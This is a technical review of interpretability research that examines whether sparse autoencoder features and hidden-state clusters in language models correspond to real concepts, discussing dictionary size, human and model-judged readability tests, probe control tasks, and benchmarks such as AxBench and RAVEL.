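The number of features in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a setting much like K. As it grows, one feature can split into several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

If larger dictionaries only split features into finer ones, a big enough dictionary might list all the basic features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. They compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on layer 8 of GPT-2, and two SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

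One test of completeness added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a technique called stitching. If the reconstruction improved, the feature had supplied something the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented the same information, which was now included twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so a feature from the larger SAE counted as new if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7 for GPT-2, or 0.4 for Gemma. Larger SAEs had both new features and finer versions of old ones, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

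Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first to test whether features can be divided. A feature for "Einstein" split into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Sparsity encourages such combinations, as it did with the four colour-and-language points. For example, a large SAE can store "blue square" as one feature instead of activating "blue" and "square" together. Leask and colleagues conclude that dictionary size is a subjective choice and suggest trying several sizes for each task.

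The paper's evidence that the set of features is incomplete is stronger than its evidence that the features are artifacts. The second SAE has its own size and sparsity settings, which could affect how it decomposes the features, and the network may not use that decomposition even if people can interpret it. The researchers are unsure whether canonical units exist.

Sparsity can also stop a general feature from activating in some cases where it should, a problem researchers call absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for "in" and another for medical text. If it learns a third feature for the medical "in", it can activate that one instead of the other two. The general "in" feature then doesn't activate on medical text. Someone reading its examples would see "in" in every setting except medicine and might conclude that the network treats the medical "in" as a different word, when only the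 SAE makes that distinction.

The number of features active at once matters separately from dictionary size. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three limits on active features. They rewrote texts without changing the meaning and measured how often an active feature stayed active. The figures below are for rare features, and those for each setting are averaged over the other.

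| Setting | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features: 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size: 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising the limit from 32 to 128 reduced the dependability of the SAE's rare features by 14.8 percentage points, while dictionary size made little difference. The higher limit also improved reconstruction, so a researcher who tuned the SAE for accuracy would have made its rare features less dependable. Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to the cutoff. With a higher limit, many features near the cutoff have almost the same strength, so a small change in wording can change which ones are included. Some rare features may represent the wording itself and should change with it, but that alone wouldn't explain why the loss grows with the limit.

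At the other extreme, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* sorts reasoning steps with SAEs of 5 to 50 features, at most three of them active per sentence. The researchers tried ten SAE sizes at six layers in each of nine models. One language model named the categories from example sentences, and another judged whether it could sort sentences by those descriptions, how well each sentence fitted its category, and how different the categories were from one another. The average of these scores rose with the number of categories but flattened at 10 to 20, and the researchers chose 5 to 15 categories, depending on the model.

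This procedure finds a convenient number of categories to describe, which suits the study's aim, but it is weak evidence that a model has that many reasoning steps. The researchers also rescaled the scores so that each model's worst setting was 0 and its best was 1, which hides how much the size mattered.

They had considered using the cosines between the SAE's directions to judge independence, but these were close to 1 in every configuration. If this is also true of the 15-feature SAE whose features nearly all reappeared with new seeds, even unrelated features could have passed the 0.7 threshold for a match.

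### Agreement between methods

The choice of method is often practical, since agglomerative clustering needs memory that grows with the square of the number of points. The usual trade-off, described in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026), is that agglomerative clustering gives coherent concepts on small datasets, while k-means handles large ones but may give less coherent concepts. The choice also affects where the borders between clusters fall. Density-based methods can follow a cluster of any shape, as *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) points out, while k-means cannot.

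Okcu and colleagues chose k-means over HDBSCAN, which left most of their sentences unclustered. Among the methods that assigned every sentence to a cluster, k-means had the best Calinski–Harabasz score, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them. But for a given number of clusters, k-means minimises the spread within them, so this score is biased towards k-means.

Rumbelow made a more informative comparison, between her EP regions and a public SAE with about 16,000 features on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. She scored several hundred thousand tokens by their cosine with each region's mean and by the strength of each SAE feature, and kept up to 100 top tokens for each. The overlap score is

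F1 = 2 × shared tokens / (tokens in list 1 + tokens in list 2)

With two full lists, a score above 0.5 means that they share more than 50 tokens. Rumbelow counts this as a strong match.

| EP regions | Regions with a strong SAE match | SAE features with a strong EP match |
|---|---|---|
| 203 | 19.7% | 0.28% |
| 325 | 13.2% | 0.25% |
| 1,193 | 13.4% | 1.1% |
| 5,129 | 11.5% | 3.3% |
| 20,295 | 10.9% | 6.7% |

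At best, one region in five has a close counterpart among the SAE features. The right-hand column is low at the top partly because 203 regions can't match thousands of different features. That doesn't explain the last row, where regions outnumber features and 93% of the features still have no close match. In that row, about 2,200 regions match at most 1,091 features, an average of about two regions per matched feature.

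The score can miss real agreement because it compares only the top 100 tokens in each list. Suppose both methods represent "in" perfectly, and the text contains 5,000 occurrences that fit equally well. If each method ranks them in its own arbitrary order, the two lists of 100 will share about two tokens, for a score of 0.02. The score also doesn't account for which tokens belong to a region, since Rumbelow ranks every token by its cosine with the region's mean. She cautions that a low score doesn't show that either method misses concepts found by the other. SAEs trained with different seeds often disagree as well, so it would help to know how two of them score on the same test.

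### Are different values of K just zoom levels?

Someone who thinks the clusters are real can reply that none of this is a problem. A small K might give the network's broad categories and a large K the finer categories within them, just as a map of countries and a map of towns differ but are both accurate.

For that to be true, each fine cluster has to lie inside one coarse cluster. Some methods guarantee this. The tree from agglomerative clustering contains the clusterings at every level, as *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras* (2015) notes. Sajjad and colleagues' 1,000 clusters therefore fit inside their 600 whatever the data look like, and the Qwen clusters nest because the method made them by splitting larger ones. A fair test has to fit each K separately.

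Even then, a high nesting score is weak evidence that the clusters are real, because small clusters nearly always fit inside large ones, even where all the borders are arbitrary. If k-means cuts the evenly filled line into halves and then separately into thirds, the middle third straddles the border between the halves, and 83% of the points lie in the half that holds most of their third. With 101 pieces instead of three, the figure is 99.5%, because only one small piece straddles the border.

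How the clusters change when K rises by one is a better sign. If the data form three tight, distant groups with smaller groups inside them, a fourth cluster should split one group and leave the others unchanged. On the evenly filled line, going from three clusters to four moves every border. Researchers would need to compare these changes with the differences between seeds at the same K, since a change no larger than those differences could be due to chance.

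Clusters can also nest perfectly without forming a hierarchy of concepts. In Rumbelow's test where yellow appeared only in brackets, the finer regions nested, but yellow divided both branches, so it was a separate attribute that appeared twice in the tree. The distance measure determines which attribute such a tree splits by first. If we multiply the language coordinate of the four points by 4, the tree splits by language first and colour second, although the information in the data hasn't changed.

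The SAE results fit poorly with a simple hierarchy, in which each feature in a larger SAE would have exactly one parent in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues found that some features in larger SAEs resembled several features in a smaller one, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square", and that others resembled none.

The question is still open for clusters of hidden states. Shafran and colleagues suggest that extra components mostly split broad concepts, but they infer this from steering results that did not consistently improve with K. They did not trace components from one MFA to the next. They released MFAs of three sizes for each layer they studied, and Rumbelow released EP dictionaries at several thresholds, so other researchers could check how well the separately fitted versions nest, without having to train anything new.

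## Do people find meaning in the clusters?

Researchers mostly judge clusters by reading them, whatever method and settings they used, and a cluster looks like a concept if its members have something obvious in common. But nearby hidden states usually come from similar text, so finding a theme in most clusters tells us little until we know how often people would find one in groups chosen some other way.

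### Three annotators and 279 clusters of BERT

*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* describes the main study with human readers. The study used agglomerative clustering to sort about 210,000 word occurrences from news text into 1,000 clusters at each layer. The researchers left out function words such as "in". They counted any group of words with a shared linguistic property, such as meaning, grammar or spelling, as a concept.

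Reading clusters is slow, so three annotators judged a random 279 of the 1,000 clusters at BERT's final layer. They saw each cluster as a word cloud, with frequent words in larger type, and could look up the sentences that the words came from. They answered two questions, each with "yes", "no" or "don't know":

1. Is the cluster meaningful?
2. Can the cluster and its sibling, the neighbouring branch of the tree, form a meaningful group together?

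After settling their disagreements, the annotators judged 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1%) meaningful. One cluster holds decimal numbers used as percentages, and its sibling holds decimals used for sums of money. Others hold places in Germany or superlatives ending in "-est". One mixes female family roles, such as "Granny" and "Aunt", with jobs such as "Maid" and "Nanny". It also includes "housekeeping" from a sentence about welfare staff that mentions no women, a kind of stereotype an auditor might want to find.

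The annotators also accepted 142 of the 187 pairs of siblings (75.9%) as meaningful groups. Percentages and sums of money each make a sensible cluster, but so do decimal numbers as a whole. The 87.1% therefore doesn't show whether the clusters' borders matter to the network.

The annotators used 174 labels, of which 152 describe meaning, 11 spelling or form, 10 word class and one position in the sentence. The large share of meaning labels may partly reflect the instructions rather than how BERT's final layer sorts words, because annotators were asked to look for meaning first, syntax second and other properties last. For example, a cluster of German surnames is also a cluster of capitalised proper nouns, but annotators following the instructions would choose the first description. Annotators also received the labels from earlier rounds, so they did not come up with all the names independently.

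Researchers measure agreement between annotators with kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the BERT study, kappa was 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement. However, these figures compare each annotator with a final answer that the annotator helped decide. On the first question, annotators matched the final answer for 91.7% of clusters on average. If the final answer always followed the majority, at most one annotator disagreed with it on any cluster, so two annotators agreed with each other on only about 83% of clusters on average. Two people who each said yes to 87% of clusters at random would agree about 78% of the time, so the kappa between annotators would be roughly 0.2. The overall share of meaningful clusters is therefore more reliable than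 the verdict on any one cluster.

*ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the annotation platform, which offers a web search and automatic labels based on known linguistic categories. It mentions six linguists, while the BERT study mentions three annotators, so perhaps three of the six judged each cluster. A suggested label could lead someone to accept a cluster they would otherwise have rejected, though it isn't clear whether the annotators saw these labels. The annotators did not judge random groups of words for comparison, so we can't tell how many of those they would have called meaningful.

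### Matches with linguistic categories

Comparing clusters with known categories automatically doesn't depend on a reader's imagination. The BERT study counted a cluster as matching a category if at least 90% of its tokens carried that label. At the final layer, 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech, 23% a pattern of capitalisation and 10% a tag for meaning. Merging the parts of speech into nine broad classes raised their share to 50%. Meaning therefore accounts for a much smaller share of these matches than of the annotators' labels.

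Sajjad and colleagues applied the same 90% threshold to seven models and averaged the results over layers. The share of clusters that matched at least one category ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in XLM-R, and was 47.2% in the version of BERT that distinguishes capitals.

Matches this close are very unlikely to arise by chance. If 40% of the words were nouns, a random group of 20 words would contain at least 18 nouns only about five times in a million. The clusters therefore group words by linguistic properties, but these properties can be shallow. Letter sequences alone account for up to 48% of clusters. Such clusters are most common in XLM-R and the other multilingual model, whose tokenisers cut words into smaller pieces. A sequence such as "ome" has no meaning, so XLM-R's high total doesn't show that its clusters are more meaningful than BERT's.

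The labels have errors too. Sajjad and colleagues trained classifiers on hand-labelled text and used them to label the news text for parts of speech, meaning and grammar. These classifiers were based on BERT, so some of the agreement with BERT's clusters could come from shared mistakes.

A cluster can also fail to match because the categories are too crude. Many of the unmatched clusters combine categories sensibly, such as countries with their adjectives, or several tenses of verbs with related meanings. Sajjad and colleagues could cover most of them with a combination of three categories, but this is limited evidence that the clusters are meaningful, because 44 part-of-speech tags alone allow 13,244 combinations of three. Even when a cluster does match, the category may not explain why its words belong together. Of the clusters that matched on capitalisation, more than 98% consisted of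 names, which the models had grouped by meaning. Labelling such a cluster "capitalised words" would be accurate but would leave out the meaning the names share.

### Telling a real cluster from a mixture

The Qwen run used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge. In each of 500 trials, the judge received two sets of 20 short passages, each with one token marked. One set came from a single cluster, and the other contained one passage from each of 20 other clusters. The judge identified the single-cluster set about 97% of the time. With SAE features in place of clusters, it was right about 79% of the time.

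A judge that always guessed would be right 50% of the time. Assuming the judge guessed only when it didn't recognise the real set, it recognised about 94% of the sets from clusters and 58% of those from SAE features. With 500 trials, this gap is far too large to be luck, but it may come from how the passages were selected.

The test used the 20 highest-ranked passages for each cluster and feature. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidates, so these were the top 0.01%. The author calculates that each of the SAE's 65,536 features had only about 39 candidates, so its 20 passages were about half of them. They would have included many weak activations, which are often hard to interpret, and the author suggests this could explain the SAE's lower score. Using 2,048 clusters doesn't remove the problem, since each cluster would still have about 5,000 candidates from the same pool.

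The figure of 39 candidates per feature may be too low. It is 2.55 million activations divided by the number of features. If those activations are tokens, the calculation doesn't account for several features being active on each token. With 50 active features per token, the average feature would have about 1,950 candidates, and its 20 passages would be the top 1%. The selection effect would then explain less of the gap. Drawing passages at random from each cluster and each feature would make this estimate unnecessary.

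Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured how much strong examples help. They adapted a 2009 test for topic models, which sort words into themes. A reader sees five passages and has to find the intruder, the only one in which a feature isn't active. The other four come from the same tenth of the feature's range of strengths, so the test can cover weak activations as well as strong ones. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

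Across 56 features from a small language model, human readers found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. A study that showed only strong examples would therefore have overstated how readable these features are. Scores also varied widely between features, with a third above 80% and one in seven below 30%.

These readers were the researchers themselves, which is a weakness. Still, the results support using language models as judges for this kind of task. Scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, and an earlier version of the Gemini model used in the Qwen test did about as well. People mostly scored higher, so there was no sign that Claude relied on patterns too obscure for people to notice.

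Even with a better judge, the Qwen test would have another problem, because any small neighbourhood of hidden states would probably pass it. Suppose k-means cut the evenly filled line of temperatures into 64 pieces with 161,000 points in each. The 20 points nearest the centre of a piece would span about one eight-thousandth of its width, so their temperatures would be almost identical. A judge could easily distinguish them from 20 temperatures scattered along the line, even though the line has no groups.

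The mixed sets are also easy to tell apart from sets drawn from a single cluster. A set from the medical "in" cluster contains 20 marked occurrences of "in", while the mixed set contains 20 assorted words. The judge can pass the test by noticing the repeated word, without recognizing that the contexts are medical. Testing for the medical meaning would require comparing the cluster with other "in" clusters, such as the one for "in" after a verb.

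*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), a study of image networks, reports an intruder test with a closer comparison, in which the intruding image came from another concept found at the same neuron or starting point. All eight participants chose correctly every time, but they answered only four such questions.

### Comparing regions with sparse autoencoders

Shafran and colleagues compared their MFAs with SAEs by asking how much of an ordinary hidden state people can interpret. For each method, they took 50 hidden states and split them into the parts that the method adds together. An MFA gives two parts, the centroid of a region and an offset within it. An SAE gives one part for each active feature. They then labelled every part as interpretable or not, and weighted it by its length:

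interpretability fraction = total length of interpretable parts / total length of all parts

The average was 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs. But the two methods did not face the same test.

The judgement of an MFA's centroid relied on a description that gpt-5-mini wrote from typical contexts of the region. For the offset, graduate students looked at the ten members of the region with the most similar offsets and the ten with the least similar. They counted the offset as interpretable if the hidden state and the ten most similar members shared a concept that was weak or absent in the other ten.

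For an SAE feature, a language model judged whether an existing description was relevant to the token in its context. Its agreement with graduate students on 100 cases had a kappa of 0.61. The descriptions come from a public website that generates them from the examples where a feature is strongest, but the feature may be much weaker on an ordinary hidden state. The MFA's offset therefore had an advantage, because it was compared with similar cases, while an SAE feature had to fit a description based on its most extreme ones. A fairer test would show people other passages where the SAE feature is about as strong as it is on the token being judged.

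The question put to the language model, whether each feature was relevant to a specific token, may also have been too narrow. A feature that represents the type of document or a topic from an earlier paragraph could have a clear meaning and still fail this test.

Weighting by length also favours the MFA, as the four colour-and-language points show. With two regions, an MFA describes (3, 1) by the centroid (3, 0) and the offset (0, 1). If people can interpret the centroid but not the offset, the fraction is 3/4, or 0.75. If all hidden states are then shifted by 10 along the colour axis, the centroid becomes (13, 0) and the fraction rises to 13/14, or 0.93, although people understand no more than before. An SAE can put the shift in its constant term, which the formula doesn't count, so if people can interpret its red feature but not its French one, its fraction stays at 0.75.

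The scores of 0.96 and 0.29 therefore show a practical difference between the two methods, but not that regions are three times as meaningful as SAE features. An MFA gives a reader two parts to consider, and people can usually make sense of both. An SAE gives many, and on average 75% of the active features had descriptions that did not fit the context.

Shafran and colleagues also checked how well people agree when they describe an MFA. The three annotators agreed perfectly on whether regions were broad or narrow (a kappa of 1). Agreement was much lower on whether directions within regions separated meaning or form, with an average kappa of only 0.29 across 58 directions. If the two answers were equally common, a kappa of 0.29 would mean agreement in about 65% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

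The low figure is unsurprising, because the individual axes within a region have no fixed meaning and can mix several kinds of variation. The labels from gpt-5-mini agreed with people's labels (average kappa 0.44) more than people's labels agreed with one another. They also met a statistical criterion for replacing a human annotator, though that criterion is easier to meet when the human annotators disagree.

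Neither check shows that people would give a region the same name. Two annotators can agree that a region is broad while one thinks it is about films and the other thinks it is about fiction.

### How a label can mislead

Anyone who names a cluster after reading examples must choose one description from many that fit. Twenty medical passages containing "in" might share a subject, a formal style, the word's position in the sentence or a source. Shafran and colleagues asked gpt-5-mini for a single clear description, told it not to list alternatives, and asked for the best available summary even when the examples were uninformative, so it was almost certain to name a theme. In a separate task, people and the model classified regions and directions. Both could answer that there was no pattern, but they rarely did.

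The choice of examples adds to the problem. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), a study of image classifiers, divides pieces of images into 25 clusters for each class and keeps only the 40 pieces nearest each centre. This makes the groups more coherent, but a label based on them may not fit the original cluster. A group can also look coherent for a trivial reason, such as when many of its patches show the same grass from one photograph.

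Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a clear theme can change completely from one dataset to another. They recorded BERT's final hidden state for 624,712 sentences from four datasets, at the position meant to summarise each sentence. For each neuron (one coordinate of the hidden state), they read the ten sentences in each dataset that activated it most.

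For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of coats, pockets and cases. Anyone who had used only one collection could have given the neuron a convincing but wrong name. Across the four collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

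Bolukbasi and colleagues also included the comparison that the BERT clustering study lacked. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a random selection or the sentences with the highest activations. Those activations were measured on neurons for some sets and along random directions in the activation space for others.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
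|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 14% | 38% |

The patterns are at least partly real, since they were much rarer in random sentences. But random directions were as readable as neurons, so a readable pattern is not evidence that a particular neuron represents a concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The four collections occupy different parts of the space, so a direction's strongest examples come from a different region in each collection. Nearby sentences have similar meanings, so the strongest examples for almost any direction share a theme. And some annotators find patterns more readily than others, with rates ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

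The finding that neighbours share meanings supports the idea that regions of the space are meaningful. But it also implies that people could find themes in many regions that no clustering algorithm had selected, just as they did for random directions.

A cluster's theme could also depend on the corpus. K-means divides the whole space into cells, so in a corpus without medical text, other occurrences of "in" could still fall into Qwen's medical cell and lead people to label it differently.

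Both the Qwen run and Shafran and colleagues' MFAs used The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and this variety helps to some extent. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a consistent pattern means more when the examples come from several of these datasets, but warns that the strongest examples could still all come from one. If every top passage for the medical "in" came from journal abstracts, for example, the cluster might represent the style of abstracts more than medicine.

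### Controls for a claim of meaning

A claim that a cluster has a particular meaning needs several controls. Readers should judge members from the whole cluster, including its edges, alongside comparison groups, without knowing which is which. Random groups show how often people find patterns in anything. Groups of neighbours around randomly chosen hidden states show whether the cluster is more coherent than an arbitrary region, and comparisons with neighbouring clusters show whether the meaning changes at the border. Researchers should also repeat the test on a second source of text, which can reveal that a label depends on the dataset, and on an untrained network, since people can find readable patterns there too.

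The studies of clusters had only some of these.

| Control | *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* | Qwen run | Shafran and colleagues' comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members from the whole cluster | Yes, in word clouds | No, only the top 20 | Partly: ordinary hidden states, but descriptions from typical contexts |
| Comparison groups | No | Yes, mixtures of other clusters | Only for offsets |
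| Human readers | Yes | No | For offsets and a check of SAE labels |
| Second source of text | No | No | No |
| Untrained network | No | No | No |

The BERT study did apply its labels to new text, but from the same news collection. The researchers first assigned each new word to the nearest centroid, which worked poorly because the clusters had irregular shapes. A classifier trained on the labelled clusters did better, with a precision of 75% on held-out data. This test measured whether new words were assigned to the right clusters, without having new readers judge whether the labels fitted.

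The results also depend on how researchers choose and score the comparison groups. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* counts a feature as readable only if a judge finds the intruder at least half the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Each feature has at least 24 trials, so an unreadable feature would rarely pass by luck. If the rule had required only a score significantly above chance, 61 of the 141 features would have passed.

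The same study shows how a control can hide a real difference. To test whether stable features are more readable, the researchers compared stable and unstable features that were active equally often, and found no difference. But the matching had left them with frequent features, almost none of which were readable in either group. Matching clusters by size could cause the same problem if the largest clusters are too broad for anyone to name.

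A blind test of Qwen's medical "in" cluster could show readers random members of that cluster and of the other "in" clusters, drawn from a corpus that the original run did not use, and ask which passages belong together. Readers might well succeed, because medical vocabulary is easy to recognise. Their success would support the label, and running the same passages through an untrained Qwen would help to show whether the model had to learn the distinction.

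## Do clusters match labelled concepts and affect what the model does?

People can find a theme in almost any group of similar texts, so independent labels and interventions on hidden states are stricter tests of whether a cluster is a concept. These tests can't fully settle the question, because a label can match something the model never uses, and an intervention can succeed even if the algorithm put the cluster's border in an arbitrary place.

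### What a probe's accuracy shows

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes do on labels that mean nothing to the model. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo's hidden states. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. ELMo can't use a classification that researchers made up after training it, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and use it to define a probe's selectivity:

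selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right, with 45 tags to choose from. The large nonlinear probe did almost as well on random tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar.

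Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

Clusters need a similar control because they also depend on word identity. A cluster that contains only the word "in" matches the label "preposition" perfectly, but it would match a tag assigned to "in" at random just as well. Counting how many clusters match random tags would show how much of the clusters' agreement with real labels comes from repeated words.

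Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so pure memorisation works best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity would have ranked it the worst probe in the study, but other tests contradicted this. A probe's score on random tags depends on how easily it can read word identity from the hidden states as well as on how much it can memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states, which takes into account how hard the labels are to extract.

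A control is more informative when it tests for a likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. The study therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

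*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode a property. This is a claim only about what information is present, and it ranks well below evidence that the model's behaviour depends on the property in Shi and colleagues' six-level scale.

### Detecting labelled concepts on AxBench

AxBench is a benchmark of 500 concepts, such as biographical information about a person or references to debugging tools. For each concept, it provides 144 training texts and 72 test texts, half of which contain the concept. Rumbelow tested exemplar partitioning (EP) on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and compared the results with those published for other methods.

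| Method | How it uses labels | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | Trains an intervention for each concept | 0.965 |
| Linear probe | Fits a direction for each concept | 0.946 |
| Difference in means | Fits a direction for each concept | 0.946 |
| EP, 5,796 regions | Chooses a region for each concept | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | Fits a classifier to word counts | 0.931 |
| Best-selected SAE feature | Chooses a feature for each concept | 0.911 |
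| Paired SAE feature | Uses the feature the concept came from | 0.755 |

EP's score comes close to the probe's, although EP built its regions without labels. Rumbelow did use labels to choose a region for each concept, scoring every region on the 144 training texts and keeping the best one. With 5,796 candidates, one may do well by luck. If the labels were random and the regions' scores independent, the best region would typically score about 0.68 on the training texts but about 0.5 on the test texts, so luck doesn't explain the 0.937.

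Most of EP's lead over the paired SAE feature comes from the search with labels. Choosing the best SAE feature with the same search raises the SAE score by 0.156, and replacing SAE features with EP regions adds another 0.026. Someone without labels for a concept couldn't do this search.

The test also doesn't depend on the regions' borders. A text's score is the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and the region's mean, even if that token belongs to another region. AxBench therefore tests whether the direction of a cluster's mean helps detect a concept, not whether the cluster's members are the cases of that concept. EP reached 0.889 with only 226 regions for the 500 concepts, so many regions must have represented more than one concept.

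The concepts come from automatic descriptions of SAE features, so the benchmark leaves out any concept that no feature in that SAE seemed to represent. The paired features did worst in the table, even though this selection might seem to favour the SAE. Many descriptions apparently don't fit their features well. Peng and colleagues add that the texts are synthetic, written to include or omit a concept.

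The bag-of-words result weakens AxBench as evidence about the model. That classifier uses only the words in a text, with no hidden states, yet it scores only 0.006 less than EP's best dictionary. At the other four thresholds Rumbelow tried, EP scored lower than the bag of words. Vocabulary alone is enough to detect most of these concepts, so EP could score highly with regions that mainly track words. Running the benchmark on an untrained Gemma would show how much of the score depends on what the model learned.

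Peng and colleagues also describe a test of SAEs on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained directly on Gemma-2-9B's hidden states, even when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. Peng and colleagues argue that this is evidence against using SAEs to detect known concepts, but not against using them to discover unknown ones. Similarly, a cluster that matches no label may still represent a concept that nobody has labelled.

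### Predicting labels from cluster membership

Rumbelow's sparse probing test depends on which region each token falls in. For each text, she computed the share of tokens in each EP region. She then trained a linear classifier on these shares to predict labels such as the sentiment of a review, the topic of a news story or a person's profession. For comparison, she trained another classifier on the text's average hidden state.

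With 203 regions, the classifier reached 82% of the accuracy of the one trained on hidden states. This rose to 85% with 1,193 regions, 89% with 5,129 and 90.5% with 20,295. Replacing each token's 2,304 coordinates with a single region number from 1 to 20,295 therefore preserves most of the information about these labels.

These percentages are lower after correcting for guessing. With 203 regions, accuracy was 0.786 using the regions and 0.959 using the hidden states. If the two labels are equally common, guessing would be right half the time, so the regions kept 62% of the hidden states' improvement over chance. With 20,295 regions, they kept about 80%.

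Classifiers that used a single region did much worse. The best of 203 regions for each label gave an average accuracy of 0.641, and choosing from 5,129 regions raised this to 0.661. Rumbelow notes that 0.641 is 98% of what a single coordinate of the hidden state achieves, but one coordinate is a weak baseline because the axes are arbitrary. These labels are spread over many regions. If one cluster had matched positive reviews and another sports news, single regions should have come much closer to the full classifier.

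We would also expect a partition with arbitrary borders to give better predictions when it has more regions. If the evenly filled line of temperatures were cut into 1,000 pieces, a classifier could learn which pieces are hot and which are cold and make almost no mistakes. Rumbelow's test would be better evidence about EP if it included a partition built around the same number of randomly chosen hidden states.

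### Editing a fact or an answer

RAVEL and MCQA test whether a method can find the part of a hidden state that controls a particular answer. RAVEL covers facts such as a city's continent, country and language, and a successful edit changes one of these without changing the others. In MCQA, the model answers multiple-choice questions, and the edit has to change the model's record of where the right answer is in the list.

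Shafran and colleagues compared their mixtures of factor analyzers (MFAs) with four other methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most and doesn't use clusters. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) uses labelled examples to choose which coordinates of the hidden state to edit, while distributed alignment search (DAS) uses them to learn new directions. The scores are percentages.

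| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
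| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beats the SAEs on all eight tasks and beats DBM on five, but DAS beats MFA on six. The comparison with SAEs is uneven, because Shafran and colleagues fitted small MFAs to the benchmarks' own training prompts, whereas the SAEs had been trained on general text. As with the SAEs, a masking step used labelled examples to choose which MFA components to edit.

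For MCQA, the layer affected the score more than the choice between these methods did. From layer 16 to layer 17 of Gemma, MFA's score rose from 36% to 80%, PCA's from 37% to 78% and the SAE's from 44% to 65%.

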